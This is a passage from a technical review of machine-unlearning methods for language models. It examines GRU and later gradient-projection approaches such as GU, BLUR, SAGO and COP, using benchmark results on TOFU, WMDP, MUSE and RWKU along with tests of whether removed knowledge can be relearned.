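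They interpret the smooth response to $\tau$ as robustness, but the range is wide. For GA with GRU on Llama-2-7B at 5%, the scores were:

| $\tau$ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | No clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQ | −29.65 | −7.75 | −8.60 | −2.95 | −3.52 |
| MU | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

At the tightest setting, the model barely forgets. At $\tau = 10$, it just passes the 0.05 threshold but loses almost a fifth of its utility. So $\tau$ largely sets the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and someone using GRU would still have to choose that trade-off.

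### Comparing models at equal utility

A method that keeps more utility but forgets less, or the reverse, is hard to rank. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared models at the same utility, using Unlearning with Control, a technique from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It mixes the parameters from before and after unlearning, with a weight chosen so that the model keeps a set share of its original utility. They applied it to GA and NPO on Phi-1.5, with these forget quality scores:

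| Base objective | Utility kept | FQ, 5% | FQ, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 85% | −22.0 → −8.6 | −35.3 → −20.8 |
| GA | 90% | −28.1 → −15.2 | −36.8 → −28.8 |
| GA | 95% | −28.1 → −18.8 | −39.8 → −33.9 |
| NPO | 85% | −15.7 → −9.5 | −31.9 → −15.2 |
| NPO | 90% | −20.1 → −12.9 | −35.3 → −18.2 |
| NPO | 95% | −25.0 → −14.0 | −38.2 → −20.8 |

GRU does better in all 12 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than the main tables provide, because a difference in utility can't explain the result. But no model comes near −3.0, a p-value of about 0.05. The best score is −8.6, a p-value of about 0.0002.

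Mixing parameters may not be the best way to reach a given utility. In the main results, WGA with GRU on Phi-1.5 at 5% kept 85% of the original utility without mixing, with a passing score of −1.95. Wang and colleagues did not include WGA in the equal-utility comparison, so it is unclear how much of this success is due to GRU rather than WGA.

### WMDP: hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark covers knowledge that a model learned in ordinary pretraining. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected four-option multiple-choice questions from experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about topics that lead to it or are closely related. Unlearning uses related documents, such as biology papers, instead of the questions, so a model must forget the subject and not just memorised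 answers.

The WMDP experiments have no retrained model for comparison. The aim is to lower accuracy on the hazardous questions to 0.25, the level of guessing, without lowering it on MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 14,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects. Wang and colleagues ran unlearning on Zephyr-7B for 20 steps and tested it on biology and cybersecurity, for which *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 and 1,987 questions.

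| Base objective | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.637 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
| GA | 0.247 → 0.247 | 0.243 → 0.245 | 0.247 → 0.285 |
| WGA | 0.248 → 0.247 | 0.265 → 0.259 | 0.245 → 0.260 |
| GD | 0.247 → 0.247 | 0.244 → 0.251 | 0.259 → 0.300 |
| NPO | 0.266 → 0.256 | 0.279 → 0.279 | 0.303 → 0.370 |
| NPO+GD | 0.271 → 0.264 | 0.349 → 0.352 | 0.472 → 0.503 |

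MMLU scores were higher with GRU in every pair, but GA, WGA and GD stayed close to chance even with it. Five of the ten runs had the same biology score, 0.2474, which suggests that these models answered every question with the same letter. Their low biology scores are a sign of general collapse rather than selective forgetting.

Only NPO+GD left a model that one might still use. It kept 67% of the original model's above-chance MMLU score without GRU and 76% with it. It also kept over half of the above-chance score on cybersecurity, so it retained more general ability than the other methods but did not fully remove the targeted knowledge.

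With GRU, cybersecurity accuracy rose slightly for GA, GD and NPO+GD, meaning that these models forgot a little less. Wang and colleagues consider such losses negligible next to the gains in retention. For WMDP, this is fair when each method is compared with and without GRU. The largest loss is 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about one point for a single accuracy score on this many questions. The MMLU gain for NPO+GD is about three points, on a much larger test. GA also improved on its poor baseline, but the resulting model is still poor.

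Wang and colleagues also combined GRU with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from the group behind WMDP. Batorski and Swoboda (2026) describe RMU in *EvoMU* as steering a model's internal activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector while keeping those on retain text close to the original model's. Adding GRU raised MMLU from 0.41 to 0.44 and lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 0.31 to 0.28, while biology accuracy stayed at 0.26.

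The RMU baseline in this comparison is unusually weak. Wang and colleagues set its parameter $\alpha$ to 100 instead of the default 1,200, citing sensitivity problems in the official implementation and the need for stable optimisation. In the loss that Li and colleagues give for CUT, a closely related method, $\alpha$ multiplies the retain term. If RMU uses $\alpha$ in the same way, the change gives the retain term a twelfth of its default weight.

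Results reported elsewhere are much better. Li and colleagues report that CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model card for *Zephyr RMU* lists 57.1% after RMU, with 31.2% on biology and 28.2% on cybersecurity. Compared with NPO+GD with GRU, MMLU accuracy is nearly seven points higher and cybersecurity accuracy is seven points lower, though biology accuracy is about five points higher. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that GRU can repair some of the damage from a badly balanced RMU, but at the default setting there may be only about one point of MMLU accuracy to recover.

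### MUSE: forgetting the Harry Potter books

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built one *MUSE* test from BBC news articles and another from the Harry Potter books. Wang and colleagues do not say which test they used, but it was probably the books test. Their model, ICLM-7B, is the one Lee and colleagues chose for the books because its pretraining data did not include them, and the original model's scores also fit that test. The forget set in the books test is the text of the novels, and the retain set is pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki.

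The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the books matches the original, and the knowledge score measures how well its answers to questions match the correct ones. Both scores are based on word overlap and range from 0 to 100.

| Base objective | Verbatim text, books | Knowledge, books | Knowledge, wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
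| Retrained model | 13.9 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| GA | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 6.7 |
| WGA | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 18.5 |
| GD | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 9.6 |
| NPO+GD | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 30.7 |

GRU again improved retention in every pair. But every unlearned model, with or without GRU, scored zero on questions about the novels, while a model retrained without the novels scored 30.1. That score is probably above zero because the wiki covers many of the same facts and some answers are easy to guess in part. Unlearning therefore removed far too much in every case. Even the best unlearned model kept less than half of the retrained model's wiki knowledge.

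Lee and colleagues found that a model unlearned with NPO+KL scored 25.0 on book knowledge and 44.6 on wiki knowledge, both closer to the retrained model's scores than those of any GRU model. The conditions differed, however, because they stopped unlearning once wiki knowledge fell below the retrained model's level, or else after ten epochs, while Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch. Wang and colleagues tested NPO+KL on TOFU but not here. Batorski and Swoboda, whose NPO baseline almost matches Wang and colleagues' NPO+GD, later reached 7.3 on book knowledge and 53.6 on wiki knowledge with a loss function that a language model had designed through repeated trials.

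Wang and colleagues also say that removal was slightly worse in some cases on MUSE, but their table contains no such case. They may have meant PrivLeak, a third removal score, which they announce in the appendix but omit from the table. PrivLeak measures whether an attacker can tell from the model's losses that it was trained on the books. Zero is ideal, and Lee and colleagues accept anything within 5 points of it. When they tested GA and NPO on the books, all versions scored between −24 and −44, including those that scored zero on both verbatim text and book knowledge. GRU's zeros on these two measures therefore do not show that it hides whether the books were in the training data.

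## Later comparisons and changes to the projection, 2025 to 2026

GRU compares the unlearning gradient with one averaged retain gradient, projects it across all parameters together, and passes the result to the AdamW optimizer. Later papers changed each of these steps. Most did not run GRU, so the evidence on which changes would improve it is largely indirect.

### Several retain gradients, and the effect of AdamW

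*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025, protects several retain gradients separately, because a step that doesn't conflict with their average can still raise the loss on some of the retain data. Suppose two retain batches have the gradients $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the unlearning gradient is $(-1, 1, 1)$. Its inner product with their average is zero, so GRU leaves it unchanged, although the step raises the loss on the first batch. The paper's method, GU, removes the component of the unlearning gradient that lies in the span of the retain gradients. This leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, and a step along it changes neither loss to first order.

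GU therefore also removes parts of the step that would have helped retention, though it adds a retain gradient to compensate. Each protected direction leaves fewer directions available for forgetting. To save memory, GU stores only a few directions per weight tensor and applies the projection only to the last layers of the network. On a model with 1 billion parameters, this added at most 3% to the running time and less than 5% to peak memory.

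GU also accounts for the optimizer, which matters for GRU because Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW. After the projection, AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by an estimate of its typical size, which can partly undo the projection. With $g_r = (1, 1)$ and $g_u = (-2, 0)$, GRU produces $(-1, 1)$, which is orthogonal to $g_r$. If AdamW then shrinks the second coordinate to a quarter, the step follows $(-1, 0.25)$, whose inner product with $g_r$ is −0.75. The retain loss then rises, though by less than without GRU, where the inner product would be −2. Other scalings can shift the step in favour of retention, but GRU's first-order guarantee does not hold under AdamW.

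The remedy is to weight the coordinates in the projection the same way the optimizer does. For AdamW, the weights are $1/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is its running average of squared gradients. Here they are 1 and 0.25. The projection then gives $(-0.4, 1.6)$, which AdamW scales to $(-0.4, 0.4)$, a vector orthogonal to $g_r$.

Zhou and colleagues' printed algorithm does not quite do this. It uses the weights $1/v$, so its steps are not exactly neutral for the retain loss, although their description of an ablation gives $1/\sqrt{v}$. The algorithm also adds back some of the removed components, up to half the length of what remains. Because of a sign error, it adds back those in which the two gradients oppose each other, which raise the retain loss.

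In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight base objectives on TOFU, with three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set. They measured extraction strength, or how easily a model reproduces the original answers, and privacy, or how closely the model resembles a retrained one under attacks that try to identify training data. The table counts how the 72 settings changed with GU:

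| Measure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength, retain set | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Extraction strength, forget set | 38 | 13 | 21 |
| Privacy | 49 | 0 | 23 |
| Model utility | 62 | 0 | 10 |

GU improved retention more reliably than forgetting, and in 29 settings no measure got worse. SimNPO benefited most. On the 3-billion-parameter model at 5%, its extraction strength fell from 0.25 to 0.11 on the forget set and rose from 0.61 to 0.80 on the retain set. With NPO in the same setting, the two extraction scores and utility all got worse.

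The optimizer's geometry seems to contribute only a small part of the gain, which is reassuring for GRU because ordinary projection does not match that geometry. For SimNPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.39 without projection, 0.21 with ordinary projection and 0.17 with projection using AdamW's weights.

The results on the other benchmarks are more mixed. On the MUSE books test, GU cut SimNPO's extraction strength from 0.14 to 0.08 and raised its retained knowledge from 0.51 to 0.60, but GD scored zero on retained knowledge with and without GU. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GU raised WGA's MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 55.0%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 24.6% to 38.2%, so the model regained much of what it should have forgotten. SimNPO alone had forgotten little, scoring 41.9% on the hazardous questions against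 the original model's 44.5%, and GU lowered this by only 0.15 points.

### Putting forgetting first

GRU and GU adjust forgetting to protect retention. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *BLUR*, put forgetting first, arguing that incomplete removal is unacceptable where the law requires deletion. They treat unlearning as a bi-level optimization problem in which the goal is to find the parameters with the lowest retain loss among those that minimise the forget loss.

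Their update keeps the whole gradient of the forget loss, $g_u$, and adds only the part of the retain gradient that is orthogonal to it:

$$u = c\, g_u + g_r - \frac{\langle g_u, g_r\rangle}{\|g_u\|^2}\, g_u .$$

The constant $c$ sets the strength of forgetting. To first order, a step lowers the forget loss by $\eta c\|g_u\|^2$ regardless of the retain gradient, but it may raise the retain loss.

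With NPO as the forget loss, BLUR improved on NPO alone in both forgetting and retention. On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached forget-quality p-values of 0.80 when forgetting 5% and 0.91 when forgetting 10%, compared with 0.40 and 0.08 for NPO. Utility rose from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.51 to 0.55, respectively, while the original model scored 0.60. On the MUSE books test, retained knowledge rose from 31.8 to 52.7, compared with 74.5 for a retrained model. BLUR still removed all knowledge of the books, while the retrained model kept 28.9.

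Reisizadeh and colleagues also say they found the opposite order of priority a poor choice, both conceptually and numerically, but they show no results for it. Methods with either priority can improve both goals over a plain sum of losses, so addressing the conflict between the goals may matter more than which goal has priority.

### Projecting by module or by parameter

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, posted April 2026) again puts retention first and changes where the correction applies. It adapts PCGrad, a multi-task method, to correct only the forget gradient, and it tests and projects each module's gradient separately instead of treating all parameters as one vector. A conflict in one module therefore no longer changes the gradients of other modules or goes undetected because those modules benefit.

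Sign-Align Gradient Optimization (SAGO) sets the update for each parameter separately. It uses the retain gradient where the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs, and the forget gradient elsewhere. For a forget gradient $g_u = (-3, 4)$ and a retain gradient $g_r = (2, 1)$, PCGrad gives $(-0.2, 5.4)$, whose first coordinate still has the opposite sign to the retain gradient's, while SAGO gives $(2, 4)$.

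SAGO's way of choosing coordinates has an advantage that Xiao and colleagues do not mention. AdamW multiplies each coordinate by a positive factor, so this rescaling cannot make a coordinate chosen by SAGO oppose the current retain gradient. AdamW's averaging over earlier steps still can.

The SAGO paper claims that SAGO's update always aligns more closely with the retain gradient than PCGrad's does. This is wrong, because SAGO discards the retain gradient when it has the same sign as the unlearning gradient in every component. For example, with an unlearning gradient $g_u = (1, 4)$ and a retain gradient $g_r = (2, 1)$, the cosine with $g_r$ is 0.65 for SAGO and 0.84 for PCGrad. Over 100 steps of a WMDP run, however, SAGO's cosine averaged 0.57, against 0.52 for PCGrad.

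Xiao and colleagues also ran GRU as a baseline. The table gives their WMDP results for Zephyr-7B in per cent, with separate runs for biology and cybersecurity.

| Base objective | Correction | Biology | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| NPO+GD | none | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| NPO+GD | GRU | 26.2 | 42.1 | 25.2 | 55.6 |
| NPO+GD | PCGrad, per module | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 |
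| NPO+GD | SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 |
| GD | none | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| GD | PCGrad, whole vector | 24.8 | 51.0 | 28.1 | 58.1 |
| GD | PCGrad, per module | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| GD | SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| RMU | BLUR | 27.6 | 53.5 | 25.6 | 55.6 |

GRU improved both forgetting and retention over plain NPO+GD, which independently supports Wang and colleagues' main claim. But Xiao and colleagues compare this result with PCGrad and SAGO applied to GD, so the methods differ in base objective as well as gradient correction. When all three use NPO+GD, GRU produces the most forgetting but preserves much less MMLU accuracy than PCGrad and SAGO in the biology run.

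Only the two PCGrad rows isolate the effect of projecting per module instead of on the whole vector. Projecting per module added 2.0 points of MMLU accuracy in the biology run and 0.4 in the cybersecurity run, and slightly improved forgetting in both. Whole-vector PCGrad had already raised MMLU accuracy from 25.1% to 51.0% in the biology run, so projecting the whole vector cannot be GRU's main weakness.

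Training settings may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues had reported 50.3% on MMLU for NPO+GD with GRU, at nearly the same biology score as in Xiao and colleagues' run. Wang and colleagues trained for 20 steps. Xiao and colleagues' default was 100, and they do not say which averaging or clipping settings they used for GRU. The BLUR paper also reported a higher score for BLUR combined with RMU, 57.0% against 53.5% in Xiao and colleagues' run.

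### What enters the projection

Xiao and colleagues describe whole-vector PCGrad as GRU's approach, but the two methods differ when the base objective includes the retain loss. GRU projects the sum of the forget and retain gradients, and this projection can cancel the retain term. PCGrad projects only the forget gradient and then adds the retain gradient.

Take $(-3, 4)$ as the gradient of the forget loss and $(2, 0)$ as the retain gradient, both with weight 1. The sum is $(-1, 4)$, and GRU projects this to $(0, 4)$. PCGrad first projects $(-3, 4)$ to $(0, 4)$ and then adds $(2, 0)$, which gives $(2, 4)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order effects are:

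| Rule | Gradient used | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (GD) | $(-1, 4)$ | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| BLUR with $c = 1$ | $(-1.72, 4.96)$ | −2.5 | +0.34 |
| GRU on GD | $(0, 4)$ | −1.6 | 0 |
| PCGrad | $(2, 4)$ | −1.0 | −0.4 |

With PCGrad, the model forgets more slowly, but the updates also repair retained knowledge, including damage that earlier steps caused through curvature or a poor estimate of the retain gradient.

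This could explain a large difference between the papers' results. Plain GD scored close to 25% on MMLU in both, but GRU raised the score only to 30.0% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, while whole-vector PCGrad raised it to 51.0%. The different training settings could also explain the gap. Running both rules on GD with the same settings would distinguish between these explanations and would need only a small code change.

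The WMDP results show little sign of the overfitting that Wang and colleagues feared adding the retain gradient would cause. Xiao and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set, and PCGrad preserved accuracy on MMLU's exam questions.

Retention was harder on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to forget 50 of them and tested its knowledge of closely related people. SAGO with SimNPO+GD preserved the most of this knowledge, but the score still fell from 85.1 to 56.9. SimNPO+GD without a correction scored 44.9, though it removed knowledge of the targeted people somewhat better, with a score of 9.0 against 12.9 with SAGO.

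### Successive deletion requests

All these methods handle a single forget set. When a provider deletes data repeatedly, a later update can restore what an earlier one removed, or push the model further in directions that already reduced its utility. In October 2026, Belieni and colleagues proposed Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which uses projection to protect earlier deletions and relies on the ordinary retain loss to protect other knowledge.

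COP works with activations, the numbers that enter each layer, instead of stored gradients. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. After each request, COP stores the main directions of the inputs that the forget set produced, as the columns of a matrix $V$. During later requests it replaces the layer's gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^\top).$$

An update in this direction does not change the layer's output for any input within the stored directions. COP projects the retain gradient too, since training on retain data could otherwise bring back deleted facts.

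If the stored directions cover an earlier example's inputs at every layer, and all other parameters are frozen, the model's output on that example stays exactly the same for any step size. This is a stronger guarantee than GRU's, which holds only to first order. But the protected space grows with every request, and once a layer's entire input space is protected, its weights can no longer change.

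Belieni and colleagues split 5% of TOFU into five requests. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with NPO, COP raised final utility from 0.456 to 0.571, but it also raised overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.21 to 0.33. With GA, COP raised utility from 0.224 to 0.566 and overlap from 0.07 to 0.38. On the smaller model with NPO, COP raised utility from 0.496 to 0.532 and also slightly improved forgetting. These are single runs, so small differences may be noise.

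They also point out that an exact guarantee requires projecting the final parameter change, after Adam's rescaling and weight decay. In their experiments, they applied AdamW after the projection, as GRU does, so the protection was only approximate.

### Whether removed knowledge returns

A model that has stopped giving an answer can still relearn it quickly. This matters especially for hazardous knowledge, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Wang and colleagues did not test for relearning, and neither did Xiao, Zhou or Belieni and their colleagues. Zhou and colleagues conclude from sample answers that GU "erases the parametric encoding" of a fact, but a changed answer does not establish this.

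Reisizadeh and colleagues did run a relearning test. They fine-tuned models that had unlearned the MUSE news articles on 600 samples from the forget set:

| Model | Verbatim text, before → after | Knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 56.6 | 43.9 → 57.6 |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.0 → 48.4 | 29.0 → 50.3 |

BLUR resisted relearning better than NPO, but fine-tuning on the forget set still restored most of the removed material. Because this fine-tuning also teaches the model those texts afresh, running the same test on a model retrained without them would show how much of the recovery is new learning.

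Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, found a similar weakness in NPO on the same articles. Training on a random part of the forget set could reverse the unlearning in a little over 100 steps. Their method, PRISM, removes conflicts between gradients and also trains the model so that forgetting survives small changes to its parameters. At each step it finds the small change that would most increase the forget loss, and trains the model to keep the loss low under that change. Yan and colleagues report that PRISM withstands relearning better than earlier methods on WMDP and MUSE.

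GRU has no comparable step, and nothing in its rule makes the unlearning harder to reverse.
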